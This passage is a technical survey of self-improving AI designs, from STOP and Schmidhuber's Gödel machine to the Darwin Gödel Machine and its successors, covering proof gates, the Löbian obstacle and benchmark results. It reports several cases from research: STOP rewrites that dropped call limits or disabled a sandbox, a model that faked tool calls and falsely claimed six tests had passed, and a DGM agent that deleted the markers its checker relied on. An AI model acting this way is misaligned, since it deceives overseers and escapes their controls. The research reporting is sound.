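A language model removes one of Eurisko's obstacles, because it can rewrite a page of code without breaking it nearly every time. In STOP, the improver is a small harness around such a model. It takes a program *s*, a utility function *u* that scores programs, and a language model *L*, and returns a new program:

s′ = I(u, s, L), ideally with u(s′) much greater than u(s).

Given a set *D* of tasks, each consisting of a utility function and a starting program, Zelikman and colleagues score an improver by the programs it produces. They call this score the meta-utility:

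û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the pairs (u, s) in D.

An improver is itself a program, and the meta-utility is a function that scores programs of that type. So each improver can receive its own code as the program to improve:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

The code below is a simplified version of one round.

```python
def improver(utility, program, model):
    prompt = program + utility.description + "Write a better version."
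    candidates = model.write(prompt, copies=3)
    return max(candidates, key=utility)

def meta_utility(candidate_improver):
    scores = []
    for utility, program in tasks:
        result = candidate_improver(utility, program, model)
        scores.append(utility(result))
    return mean(scores)

new_improver = improver(meta_utility, source_code(improver), model)
```

In the last line, the improver sends its own code to the model, which writes three alternatives. Suppose the first keeps a list of its best attempts and develops the most promising, the second works on one function at a time, and the third contains a bug. The meta-utility runs each alternative on every task and averages the scores of the programs it returns. If the averages are 66%, 62% and 40%, the first alternative becomes the new improver, and in the next round it rewrites its own code. Each round takes many model calls,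 because every candidate improver calls the model on every task while it is being scored.

The rule for choosing the winner (the gate) is a line of the improver's own code, so STOP can rewrite it. The evaluator is outside the code that STOP can rewrite. STOP also has no separate step that compares the new improver with the old one and restores the old one if it was better.

### Results with strong and weak models

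Zelikman and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a problem called learning parity with noise. A program receives strings of ten bits, each labelled according to whether a hidden subset of its positions contains an odd or even number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program must predict the correct labels for new strings. The utility was average accuracy on 20 instances. The test used 50 instances that played no part in the improvement.

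With GPT-4, the seed improver scored about 61%. The mean test score over five runs rose during the first one to three rounds of self-improvement, although individual runs sometimes got worse. A simpler program that repeatedly asked the model to improve the best solution so far, until its budget ran out, scored 64.2%. GPT-4 often proposed beam search, which the first alternative in the example above uses. It also proposed genetic algorithms, but many could not have worked because they changed characters or lines at random.

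The researchers then tested one of the better improvers, taken after four rounds, on five tasks they had not optimised it for.

| Task | Starting program | After seed improver | After improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance (a programming-contest puzzle) | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Modified quadratic assignment (placing facilities cheaply) | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT (satisfying a set of logical conditions) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
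| Maxcut (dividing a network to cut many links) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

This comes close to a swap test, since both improvers started from the same programs. The improved version did better on every task, though only barely on quadratic assignment. However, the comparison covers only one improved version, which the researchers chose because it had done well, and some of its advantage may come from using more of the permitted model calls.

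The same loop made weaker models worse. GPT-3.5 started at 65%, higher than GPT-4, because GPT-4 more often wrote elaborate solutions that ran out of time. But GPT-3.5's mean score fell over 25 runs, and only 12% of the runs improved it by at least 3%. A model's initial score therefore did not predict whether it could improve the improver.

GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. Some of its improvers replaced random strings in the code, which did little damage to a short starting program but broke the improver's own longer code. Lenat had run into a similar problem when edits that worked on short definitions ruined page-long heuristics. In other runs, most of GPT-3.5's rewrites were so harmful that the best improver was one that accidentally returned its input unchanged, and progress stopped. The performance of Mixtral, an open model, declined more slowly because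 many of its edits were harmless changes to documentation or prompts.

A bad rewrite can do lasting damage in a loop like this, since the damaged improver writes and selects the next one. The 2023 results show that whether the improver gets better or worse can depend on the strength of the model. Zelikman and colleagues thought STOP was unlikely to work consistently with any open model of the time. Later models have far surpassed all three that the researchers used, so the threshold they observed is weak evidence about current models.

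### What stayed fixed

STOP did not change the model's weights, the tasks, their utility functions, the meta-utility or the number of rounds. Zelikman and colleagues therefore called it "not full recursive self-improvement". Earlier theorists had imagined a system that could refine every part of its own code, whereas STOP could refine only the harness that called the model. The researchers also did not think its harnesses were better than those experts wrote by hand. In *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, Li, Li and Li (2026) compare four systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a later self-editing agent. They also rate STOP's recursion as partial, because it is limited to rounds of improving the harness.

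Another limit of the fixed meta-utility is that it measures how well an improver improves the task programs, while the next round depends on how well it improves an improver. Zelikman and colleagues expected the two abilities to go together but acknowledged that they might not. This possible mismatch is one reason a run could get worse after a promising round.

### Scores and limits within the program's reach

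STOP's improvers had limits on how often they could call the model and the utility function. When the researchers did not strictly enforce these limits, most early programs stayed within them anyway. But programs that exceeded them scored better, so the improver selected those. Some rewrites dropped the limits from the improver's code as a "simplification", and at least one tried to create a new model object with a larger allowance.

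The researchers also tested whether models would disable a sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted code. In 10,000 rewrites of the seed improver, GPT-4 disabled it in 0.42% and GPT-3.5 in 0.12%, according to a simple search for suspicious strings. Adding a comment in the code that told the model not to change the setting did not lower these rates. They rose to 0.46% and 0.17%, although the increases were not statistically significant. The models' comments about removing the sandbox included reasons such as efficiency. The test counted single rewrites, so it does not show how often the full loop would have kept the ones that disabled the sandbox.

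One rewritten improver led to an "accuracy" of more than 1,000% on the parity task. The original utility function counted the predictions that matched the correct labels and divided by the number of test strings, but the predictions came in an array of an unexpected shape. For example, if code compares a column of 30 predictions with a row of 30 labels, it makes 900 comparisons. If half of them match, the calculated accuracy is 450/30, or 1,500%.

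H59 had raised its Worth by altering a record it should not have been able to edit, and Lenat's protected code was a reasonable response. Such protection would not have helped with the parity task, because STOP already could not rewrite its utility function, and the rewritten improver never changed it. The inflated score came from an ordinary output that the function's programmers had not anticipated.

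## The Gödel machine: rewriting only after a proof

STOP kept whichever improver scored highest in trials, and the "accuracy" of more than 1,000% showed how a trial can mislead. Twenty years earlier, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a much stricter test. His *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving from a set of axioms that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine.

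### The solver, the proof searcher and the axioms

The machine's initial software has two parts, a solver and a proof searcher. The solver interacts with the outside world and can be any existing method, such as a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The proof searcher runs alongside it, looking for a piece of code, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*, and a proof that running this code would be worthwhile. The code may rewrite the solver, the proof searcher or both.

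Whether a rewrite is worthwhile depends on a utility function. Schmidhuber's main example is the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env].

Here s is the complete state of the computer (including its software), Env is the state of the environment, r is the reward at each time step, and T is the machine's last time step. The function accounts for the time spent searching for proofs, because the search uses some of the time steps before T.

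The proof searcher can use only the axioms, what they imply, and what it reads from the machine's memory. Schmidhuber lists six groups of axioms.

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How the computer's state changes from one step to the next | The instruction pointer rises by one unless the program jumps |
| Reward | The value of inputs and the cost of computing and acting | Total reward rises by 3 when a certain input is 11 |
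| Environment | How inputs may depend on the machine's outputs | Inputs follow an unknown distribution from a known set |
| Uncertainty and strings | Arithmetic, probability and the handling of symbols | The standard rules of probability |
| Initial state | The starting contents of memory, including the machine's own code | Bits 7 to 9 start as 010 |
| Utility | The overall goal | The formula above |

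A program can contain a full description of itself without being endlessly long, even though the description must include itself. Zhang and colleagues explain the standard way to do this, a program known as a quine. It stores a template of itself as data, and its instructions fill a gap in the template with a copy of the template. The result is the program's complete source code. They use the same technique to construct a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and modifies itself. They argue that, under a suitable definition, this program is equivalent to a Gödel machine.

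### The target theorem

The proof searcher runs short programs called proof techniques, which build proofs one line at a time. One instruction adds an axiom, another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines, and another records the current contents of part of the memory as a fact. No instruction can add an invalid line, so the machine doesn't need to check a finished proof separately.

The search succeeds when a proof ends in a *target theorem*:

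u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)].

The switchbit is a single bit in memory. If it is 1 at time t₁, the machine runs the new code; otherwise it keeps its present code. Informally, the theorem is that the machine can expect more reward by switching at t₁ than by not switching. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking and switching take time.

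An instruction called check() then confirms that enough time remains before t₁, sets the switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to the new code. No other instruction can set the bit or start the new code.

In Eurisko, Lenat had to put some code where the rest of the program could not modify it. A Gödel machine has no protected software. It can replace its proof searcher, axioms, check() or utility function, but only after the rewrite meets the existing proof requirement. A new utility function that assigned huge rewards for nothing would not pass, because the machine uses the old function to compare its future with and without the rewrite.

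### Why one proof covers later rewrites

A rewrite might help immediately but damage the machine's ability to find further improvements. The target theorem covers this because each side of the inequality includes everything that happens until the end of the machine's life, including later rewrites.

Suppose a machine has 900,000 steps left and its solver earns 1 point every 1,000 steps. Rewrite A takes 10,000 steps to install, doubles the rate, and deletes the proof searcher to save memory. With A, the machine would earn 1,780 points, compared with 900 from the present solver alone. But suppose the axioms also imply that the present proof searcher will find and install rewrite B within 50,000 steps, and that B triples the original rate. Keeping the present software is then worth at least 50 + 2,550 = 2,600 points. The target theorem for A is therefore false, so a machine with true axioms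 cannot prove it.

If A keeps the proof searcher, the searcher would find and install B 50,000 steps after A starts running. Switching to A is then worth 100 + 2,520 = 2,620 points, and the theorem is true.

For a Gödel machine, proving that a rewrite is good includes proving that its effects on later rewrites are good. The machine therefore needs no separate system to improve how it improves itself. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the meta-levels into one.

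The same feature makes target theorems hard to prove, because a proof has to establish an upper limit on how much the machine could gain from anything else its searcher might find. Schmidhuber points out that the machine doesn't have to calculate either side of the inequality exactly, only show which is larger. He also gives a relaxed version that replaces ">" with "≥", so that the machine adopts any change it can prove will not make things worse.

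### What "globally optimal" means here

Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem* states that, if the axioms are consistent, running the new code is better than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This follows from the example above, because the value of waiting already includes every alternative the searcher would go on to find. The claim is narrower than "globally optimal" suggests, since it doesn't rule out a far better program that the searcher would never prove to be better.

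Some improvements have no such proof. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent axiom system of this kind leaves some true statements unprovable. If the benefit of a rewrite is one of those statements, a Gödel machine cannot make the rewrite, even with unlimited computing power. Earlier, *The Self-Improvement Problem* showed that a gate that always returns an answer cannot accept all real improvements and reject everything else. Schmidhuber's design drops the requirement to accept all real improvements.

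Schmidhuber replied that if no proof exists, "then humans cannot do much either". That is true of proving theorems, but engineers routinely improve software without proving that their changes help. They try a change and undo it if the results are bad. Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm used the same method, undoing self-modifications that had not led to faster gains in reward. He regarded the Gödel machine as much more powerful in theory because it could rule out a bad rewrite before running it.

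The guarantee also depends on the axioms being true, and consistent axioms can still describe the wrong environment or the wrong goal. If the utility axioms had included STOP's faulty accuracy function, a Gödel machine could have proved that exploiting the fault was an improvement.

### The cost of finding a proof

Schmidhuber's initial proof searcher tries proof techniques in phases. It gives each technique w a probability P(w), which falls as w gets longer. In phase i, it runs every technique whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ for up to 2ⁱP(w) steps. In phase 10, for example, a technique with a probability of 1/4 gets up to 256 steps, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 gets a single step.

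If some technique w would produce the proof in f steps, the search takes at most about f/P(w) steps, where P(w) is the probability the search initially assigns to w. Computer scientists call this an optimal order of complexity, because 1/P(w) is a constant that does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. The constant can still be enormous. If the programming language has 20 instructions and the technique is 50 instructions long, 1/P(w) is 20⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵. A computer running 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 10⁴⁷ seconds to run that many steps, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

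The machine may improve its own searcher, and Schmidhuber considered this its main advantage over earlier designs with fixed searchers. But it must find the first such improvement with its original, slow searcher. He suggested adding useful theorems to the axioms so that the machine would not have to prove them from scratch, but left open which theorems to add.

Language models may let the search take much less computation. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that a language model can now propose both a modification and a proof, and that the modification is accepted only if the proof passes a small proof checker. The model doesn't have to be reliable, because an invalid proof will fail the check.

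### Edits whose benefits are hard to state

Some target theorems should be easy to prove. Schmidhuber imagines a machine whose initial solver earns no reward during a very long set-up phase, in an environment where pressing a lever always earns the maximum reward. A short proof could show that the machine should stop setting up and press the lever.

The edits that developers make to a coding agent are different. For example, the nightly script groups failures by cause before it proposes changes. To prove that this grouping helps, the machine would need axioms about the language model's billions of weights, next month's bug reports and what counts as a correct fix. An axiom could list the weights, but no one has a formal description of future bug reports, and often there isn't one of a correct fix either. Without those descriptions, the theorem can't be stated, so a faster proof searcher would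 not help.

Schmidhuber handles uncertainty by expressing it in the axioms. They can state that inputs come from some unknown distribution in a known set, and the machine can then prove statements about expected reward. But if the set is very broad, few useful edits will have a provable benefit, and if it is narrow, it may exclude the actual distribution of inputs.

### Rice's theorem

By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property of input-output behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. One property the theorem covers is fixing every bug in a given list.

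Schmidhuber acknowledged that, taken to its extreme, the theorem may mean that only trivial improvements are provable. But he thought it mattered little for a real machine, which will meet only a limited number of events in its lifetime, whereas the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs. This answer is incomplete, because a machine could use up its whole lifetime checking its behaviour on every event.

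The Gödel machine only needs a proof about the specific rewrite it is considering. Programmers often prove facts about particular programs, even though no method works for all programs. Rice's theorem therefore rules out a proof check that can assess every possible rewrite, but it allows one that can approve many useful rewrites.

### The Löbian obstacle

A more specific problem arises when the new code will also prove theorems and act on them. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, including in their goals. The paper calls these "tiling" agents because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward design runs into a problem the paper calls the *Löbian obstacle*, after the logician Martin Löb.

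Suppose an agent acts only if an axiom system T proves that the action is safe. It is considering building a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. If the successor is much more capable, the agent cannot predict each of its actions. It might instead reason that the successor's actions will be safe because the successor will act only when T proves an action safe, and whatever T proves is true.

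But T cannot in general prove that whatever it proves is true. Let φ be the statement "this action is safe", and let □φ mean "T proves φ". The agent needs T to prove □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it can also prove φ itself. The argument is short:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ.
2. Add the assumption "not φ" to T. The enlarged system then proves "not □φ", which means that T does not prove φ.
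3. If T does not prove φ, adding "not φ" to T creates no contradiction. So the enlarged system proves that it is itself consistent.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So "not φ" contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.

The agent could check each of the successor's proofs before letting it act, but would then lose most of the benefit of building a faster successor. If T proved □φ → φ for every statement φ, it would also prove false statements such as 0 = 1.

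This affects even Schmidhuber's example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. Finding rewrites sooner is useful only if they are good, and the natural reason to expect good rewrites is that the machine will have proved them good. The collapse of meta-levels still holds for any target theorem that the machine has proved, but Löb's theorem rules out the most obvious way to prove one when the new code keeps searching for proofs. The lever example avoids this difficulty because no later rewrite could earn more than the maximum.

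### Proposed ways round it

One solution is to give each successor a weaker axiom system. T₁ consists of a base system, T₀, plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same principle for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can trust a successor that uses T₄, but the chain ends at T₀ after five generations. Starting with a higher-numbered system only delays the end, and each generation can prove less than the one before, so this approach is a poor basis for open-ended self-improvement.

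Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical methods that avoid the obstacle, but wrote that these only partly addressed the underlying puzzles about how a rational agent can trust itself. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, showed that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors in environments with a specific causal structure. The agent must be able to prove some basic facts about its environment, so the result may not apply to messier environments.

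Another approach is to replace proof with probability. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. It studies agents that choose what they would have wanted to commit to in advance, an approach called updateless decision theory. Its simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. For every plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it, so an agent whose utility depends only on outward behaviour never strictly prefers to modify itself. But such an agent does all its planning in one enormous calculation, so it never has to trust a later version of itself to work something out.

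Agents that choose one action at a time are more realistic, but they can fail to coordinate with themselves. Suppose an agent gets $10 for pressing a green button twice or $5 for pressing a red button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red now, even though pressing green both times would earn more. It would gain by rewriting itself to plan both choices together. Demski and colleagues prove that these agents don't prefer to modify themselves, but only by assuming that such cases never arise, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". Their theorems also don't show how an agent would recognise a rewrite that was an improvement.

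*Logical induction*, published by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues in 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a betting market in which no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Over time, a logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs, so if it assumes that it will later consider a statement very likely, it already considers the statement likely. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this because the inductor never has to prove that its later beliefs are true. But the guarantee holds only in the long run and doesn't limit how wrong the inductor might be about a particular rewrite. The published algorithm is also far too slow to use. And an agent that builds a successor has to trust the successor's decisions as well as its beliefs.

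The more general problem is how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), introduced work on this problem by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who called such reasoning "Vingean reflection". Developers face the same problem when they want to know whether a system they cannot predict in detail will keep its safety properties.

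### A small proof gate that works

Amin built a gate that requires a much weaker theorem than Schmidhuber's. It accepts a change to an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) only with a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The proof must show that the change is a *conservative extension*, meaning it may add new behaviour but must preserve what the interpreter already does.

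One change made the interpreter treat a number as an instruction to multiply, so that `(2 3 4)` gave 24. The expression `(+ 1 2)` still gave 3, and the gate accepted the change. Another change would have doubled every numerical result, so that `(+ 1 2)` gave 6. No valid proof could exist for that change, so the gate refused it. The interpreter can also change the gate's rules, but only through another gate one level up. People still have to trust Lean's small proof-checking program.

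A useless addition would pass this gate, because the proof concerns only existing behaviour. That also makes the proof practical, since it needs no axioms about future inputs or rewards and doesn't have to compare a change with everything the system might find later.

A full Gödel machine would guarantee that it made only rewrites whose benefit it could prove from its axioms. The benefit would be real only if the axioms correctly described the goal, the computer and the world around it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent is part of its environment, so its model of the environment has to fit inside that environment. Any practical set of axioms will therefore leave things out. Schmidhuber recognised that physical hardware makes errors, and suggested a version in which theorems hold only with some probability. The guarantee would then hold with high probability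 rather than certainty, and the probabilities would still depend on the axioms.

Nobody has been able to supply such axioms for a realistic task, and even with them, the initial proof search could take longer than the machine's lifetime. Trusting a successor that searches for its own proofs also remains difficult. Researchers who build self-editing agents have therefore mostly replaced the proof with tests. Schmidhuber is among them. He co-wrote *Huxley-Gödel Machine* with Wang, Piękos and colleagues. It describes a coding agent that approximates the optimal self-improving machine by using test results to estimate which versions are likely to lead to better ones.

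## The Darwin Gödel Machine: rewriting after a benchmark test

A test-running tool designed for one project can confuse a coding agent in another, so it is hard to predict whether adding the tool will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces Schmidhuber's proof with an experiment. The system (DGM) has a coding agent rewrite its own code and then runs the rewritten agent on programming tasks. It also borrows from biological evolution by keeping a large population of agents, including many that score worse than their parents.

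### The agent and the archive

The DGM starts with one small agent written in Python. The agent uses a language model whose weights never change, and it has two tools. One runs shell commands, and the other views and overwrites files. The agent's tools, prompts and workflow are files in its own repository, so it can rewrite any of them. It cannot rewrite the procedure that stores agents and chooses which one to modify next.

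A new agent enters the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit a codebase. The DGM discards the rest. This gate is much looser than a Gödel machine's theorem, because the new agent doesn't have to be any better than the old one. The benchmark score matters later, when the DGM chooses parents. Each agent has the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the fraction of tasks it solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. Its chance of becoming a parent is its share of the total weight. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. After nine working children its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20%. The search therefore moves on from a strong agent that it has already tried many times, and weaker agents always have some chance.

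### One generation

SWE-bench is a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. The agent edits the project's code, and hidden tests determine whether it has solved the problem. In the DGM's run on this benchmark, agent 24 came from a parent that could view part of a file but could edit a file only by overwriting all of it. A generation has four steps:

1. **Diagnosis.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's source code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It chooses one improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
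2. **Self-modification.** The parent treats the request as an ordinary coding task in its own repository. Agent 24's parent replaced the overwrite command with one that swaps one passage of text for another. The new command returns an error if the old passage is missing or occurs more than once. The parent also wrote five tests for it.
3. **Evaluation.** The child attempts 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, another 50. A child that solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts 140 more.
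4. **Archiving.** The working child joins the archive with its score. Many later agents in the run built on agent 24.

The details of an edit can matter as much as the idea behind it. Li and colleagues point out that two agents in this run received finer-grained editing tools, but one scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%. The two agents probably attempted different numbers of tasks, since 40.5% of 60 is not a whole number.

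The diagnosis step also weakens the separation between improver and evaluator. Along with the log, o1 receives the hidden tests for the failed task and their results, so its request could in principle include hints about particular tasks. o1 is instructed to request only general improvements. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of solutions tailored to the tests.

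### Scores after 80 iterations

Over 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The agents ran on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000.

The researchers also ran the DGM on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages. The agents used OpenAI's o3-mini to attempt these tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rewrite themselves. The best score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on a subset of 50 tasks, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some drop is likely when researchers pick the best of many agents by their scores on a small set of tasks, because the winner has often been lucky on those tasks. The 50.0% on SWE-bench also comes from a subset and may be too high for the same reason.

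The best agents could view a range of lines, summarise a conversation that had grown too long for the model, and retry when a patch was empty or changed only the tests. They also wrote several patches for one problem and used a model to choose among them.

Three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gain there is repeatable. Zhang and colleagues gave no such figures for SWE-bench, where a run costs far more.

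### What self-modification and the archive added

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three restricted versions. The Polyglot scores are for the 50-task subset.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the best scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

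In a version of the DGM where the original agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. Self-modification therefore accounts for at most 11 of the 30 points. Some of those 11 may come from extra spending, because the full DGM cost about $22,000 and the other version cost $10,000.

The share of new agents that could still edit code is more direct evidence about the improver. It was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% with the fixed improver. This suggests the modified agents edited their own code better than the original did, although they were also editing different code.

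Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because one bad edit made every later edit harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A rule requiring each rewrite to raise the score would have rejected both.

### Transfer to other models and tasks

After the run had finished, Zhang and colleagues changed the model or the benchmark to test whether the DGM had only fitted its harness to the original model or benchmark. If it had, the gains should disappear.

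| Evolved on | Tested on | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

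The Darwin Gödel Machine paper concludes that the improvements generalise across models. This is fair for the SWE-bench agent, but the Polyglot agent gained only about one point with either of the other models. The best evidence of a general improvement is the SWE-bench agent's score of 28.9% on Polyglot. No Polyglot task had influenced that agent's development, yet it scored nearly as high as the agent evolved on Polyglot, which reached 30.7%.

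### The later verdict on SWE-bench Verified

The researchers used SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people had filtered to remove unsolvable tasks. That filtering now looks unreliable. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems from the subset, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of these problems had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the subset's problems in training. The research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September.

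The 50.0% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the agent could fix a real bug. The rise from 20.0% is more reliable, because both agents used the same model and so had the same training data behind them. But the DGM also used these tests to choose parents and diagnose failures, so it may have favoured agents whose patches matched the peculiarities of a faulty test. The Polyglot results avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues chose Polyglot partly because models were less likely to have trained on it.

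### The agent that removed its markers

In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without calling any tool. In one log, the agent reported that six tests had passed, although it had not run them. Zhang and colleagues tried using the DGM to fix this, replacing the usual benchmark score with a score for honest tool use.

The agent's code recorded a marker whenever a tool actually ran. If the marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. On each of three SWE-bench tasks, an agent could earn one point for not imitating tool calls and another for using tools in every call to the model.

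Over 150 iterations, agent 96 reached 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means. Its ancestors had improved the logging and then tried methods such as deleting invented tool calls from the output. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because it removed the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool calls, but the checker could no longer detect them.

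The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents during self-modification, and they reported that agents gamed the checks more often when the functions were visible. Hiding the functions was not enough to prevent this, because the checker relied on markers produced by code that the agent could edit.

Zhang and colleagues called the result "objective hacking" and took it as support for Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. They suggested that future work could explore an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest. Lenat had added similar protected code to Eurisko after H59 gamed its Worth. In the DGM, such protection would have to cover both the markers and the checker.

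### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built a similar system without the DGM's weighted choice of parents or its separate diagnosing model. In their Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), the best agent so far looks through the archive, chooses an improvement and makes it. The improver and the task agent are therefore the same program. "Best" takes account of money and time as well as accuracy:

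U = 0.5p + 0.25(1 − min(1, c/10)) + 0.25(1 − min(1, t/300)).

Here p is the benchmark score from 0 to 1, c is the cost per problem in dollars, and t is the time in seconds. An agent that runs out of time on a problem loses half its utility. Suppose one agent scores 50% at $2 and 120 seconds per problem, which gives a utility of 0.60. A second agent scores 40% at $1 and 60 seconds, which gives 0.625. SICA would use the second agent as its next improver, although that agent solves fewer problems.

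The score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53% in a 15-iteration run that cost about $7,000. Progress was uneven, with scores of 47% at iteration 9, 27% at iteration 13, 53% at iteration 14 and 51% at iteration 15. With only 50 tasks, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 7 points, so small differences between versions mean little, but the overall rise is too large to dismiss as luck.

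In a separate experiment on mathematics and science questions, where the model alone was already strong, scores barely improved. The main agent often just passed the question to a sub-agent based on o3-mini, and Robeyns and colleagues suspected that adding crude reasoning steps had interrupted that model's own reasoning.

SICA's 53% doesn't show that it is better than the DGM, because the two systems faced different tasks and SICA started with a more sophisticated agent, which had several sub-agents and an overseer to stop it getting stuck. Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce SICA's approach with the version that always modifies the best-scoring agent, and that version reached 39.7% under the DGM's conditions. This result favours the DGM's wider search, though the imitation ranked agents by score alone.

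### Gödel Agent

The DGM's agents rewrite files and then start again as a new version. The agent that Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, built changes its own program in memory while it is running, a technique that programmers call monkey patching. If π is the agent's method for doing tasks and I is its method for improving, each update is

(πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁) = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g),

where r is the latest score and g is the goal. As in the equation for self-improving robots, the improver is among the things it can change. The DGM, by contrast, has a fixed procedure for diagnosing failures and writing requests. *Hyperagents* (2026) later extended the DGM with an improver that agents can edit.

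Gödel Agent uses a language model to choose changes to its own code based on feedback, without requiring proof that the changes will help. Using GPT-3.5, it scored higher on four benchmarks than Meta Agent Search, a system with a fixed improver. It scored 64.2% against 53.4% on multilingual mathematics problems, but on the other three benchmarks the difference was at most 1.5 points and the confidence intervals overlapped. The comparisons also don't show whether the agent's edits to its improver caused any of the gain.

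Robeyns and colleagues did not regard Gödel Agent as a full coding agent, because it had special functions for editing small parts of itself and was tested on answering questions. Gödel Agent's improver is more open to change than the DGM's, but there is less evidence that the agent can do difficult software work.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent with a better coding score is also better at improving itself, since self-modification is a coding task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) is based on evidence against this assumption. Its developers found that an agent's benchmark score poorly predicted how well its descendants would do. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this problem as a mismatch between performance and self-improvement potential.

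The HGM therefore scores an agent by the combined results of its *clade*, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. This measure is called clade metaproductivity. In the following example, every agent has attempted the same number of tasks.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Own score | 45% | 35% |
| Children's scores | 30%, 28%, 25% | 44%, 48% |
| Clade average | 32% | 42% |
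| Weight in the DGM | 0.094 | 0.061 |

The DGM would be about one and a half times as likely to choose A as B, even though A's children have all been worse than A. The HGM would favour B.

The choice is still partly random. The HGM keeps a probability distribution for each clade's success rate, draws one value from each distribution and expands the agent with the highest draw. This method, called Thompson sampling, gives lightly tested clades a reasonable chance because their distributions are wide.

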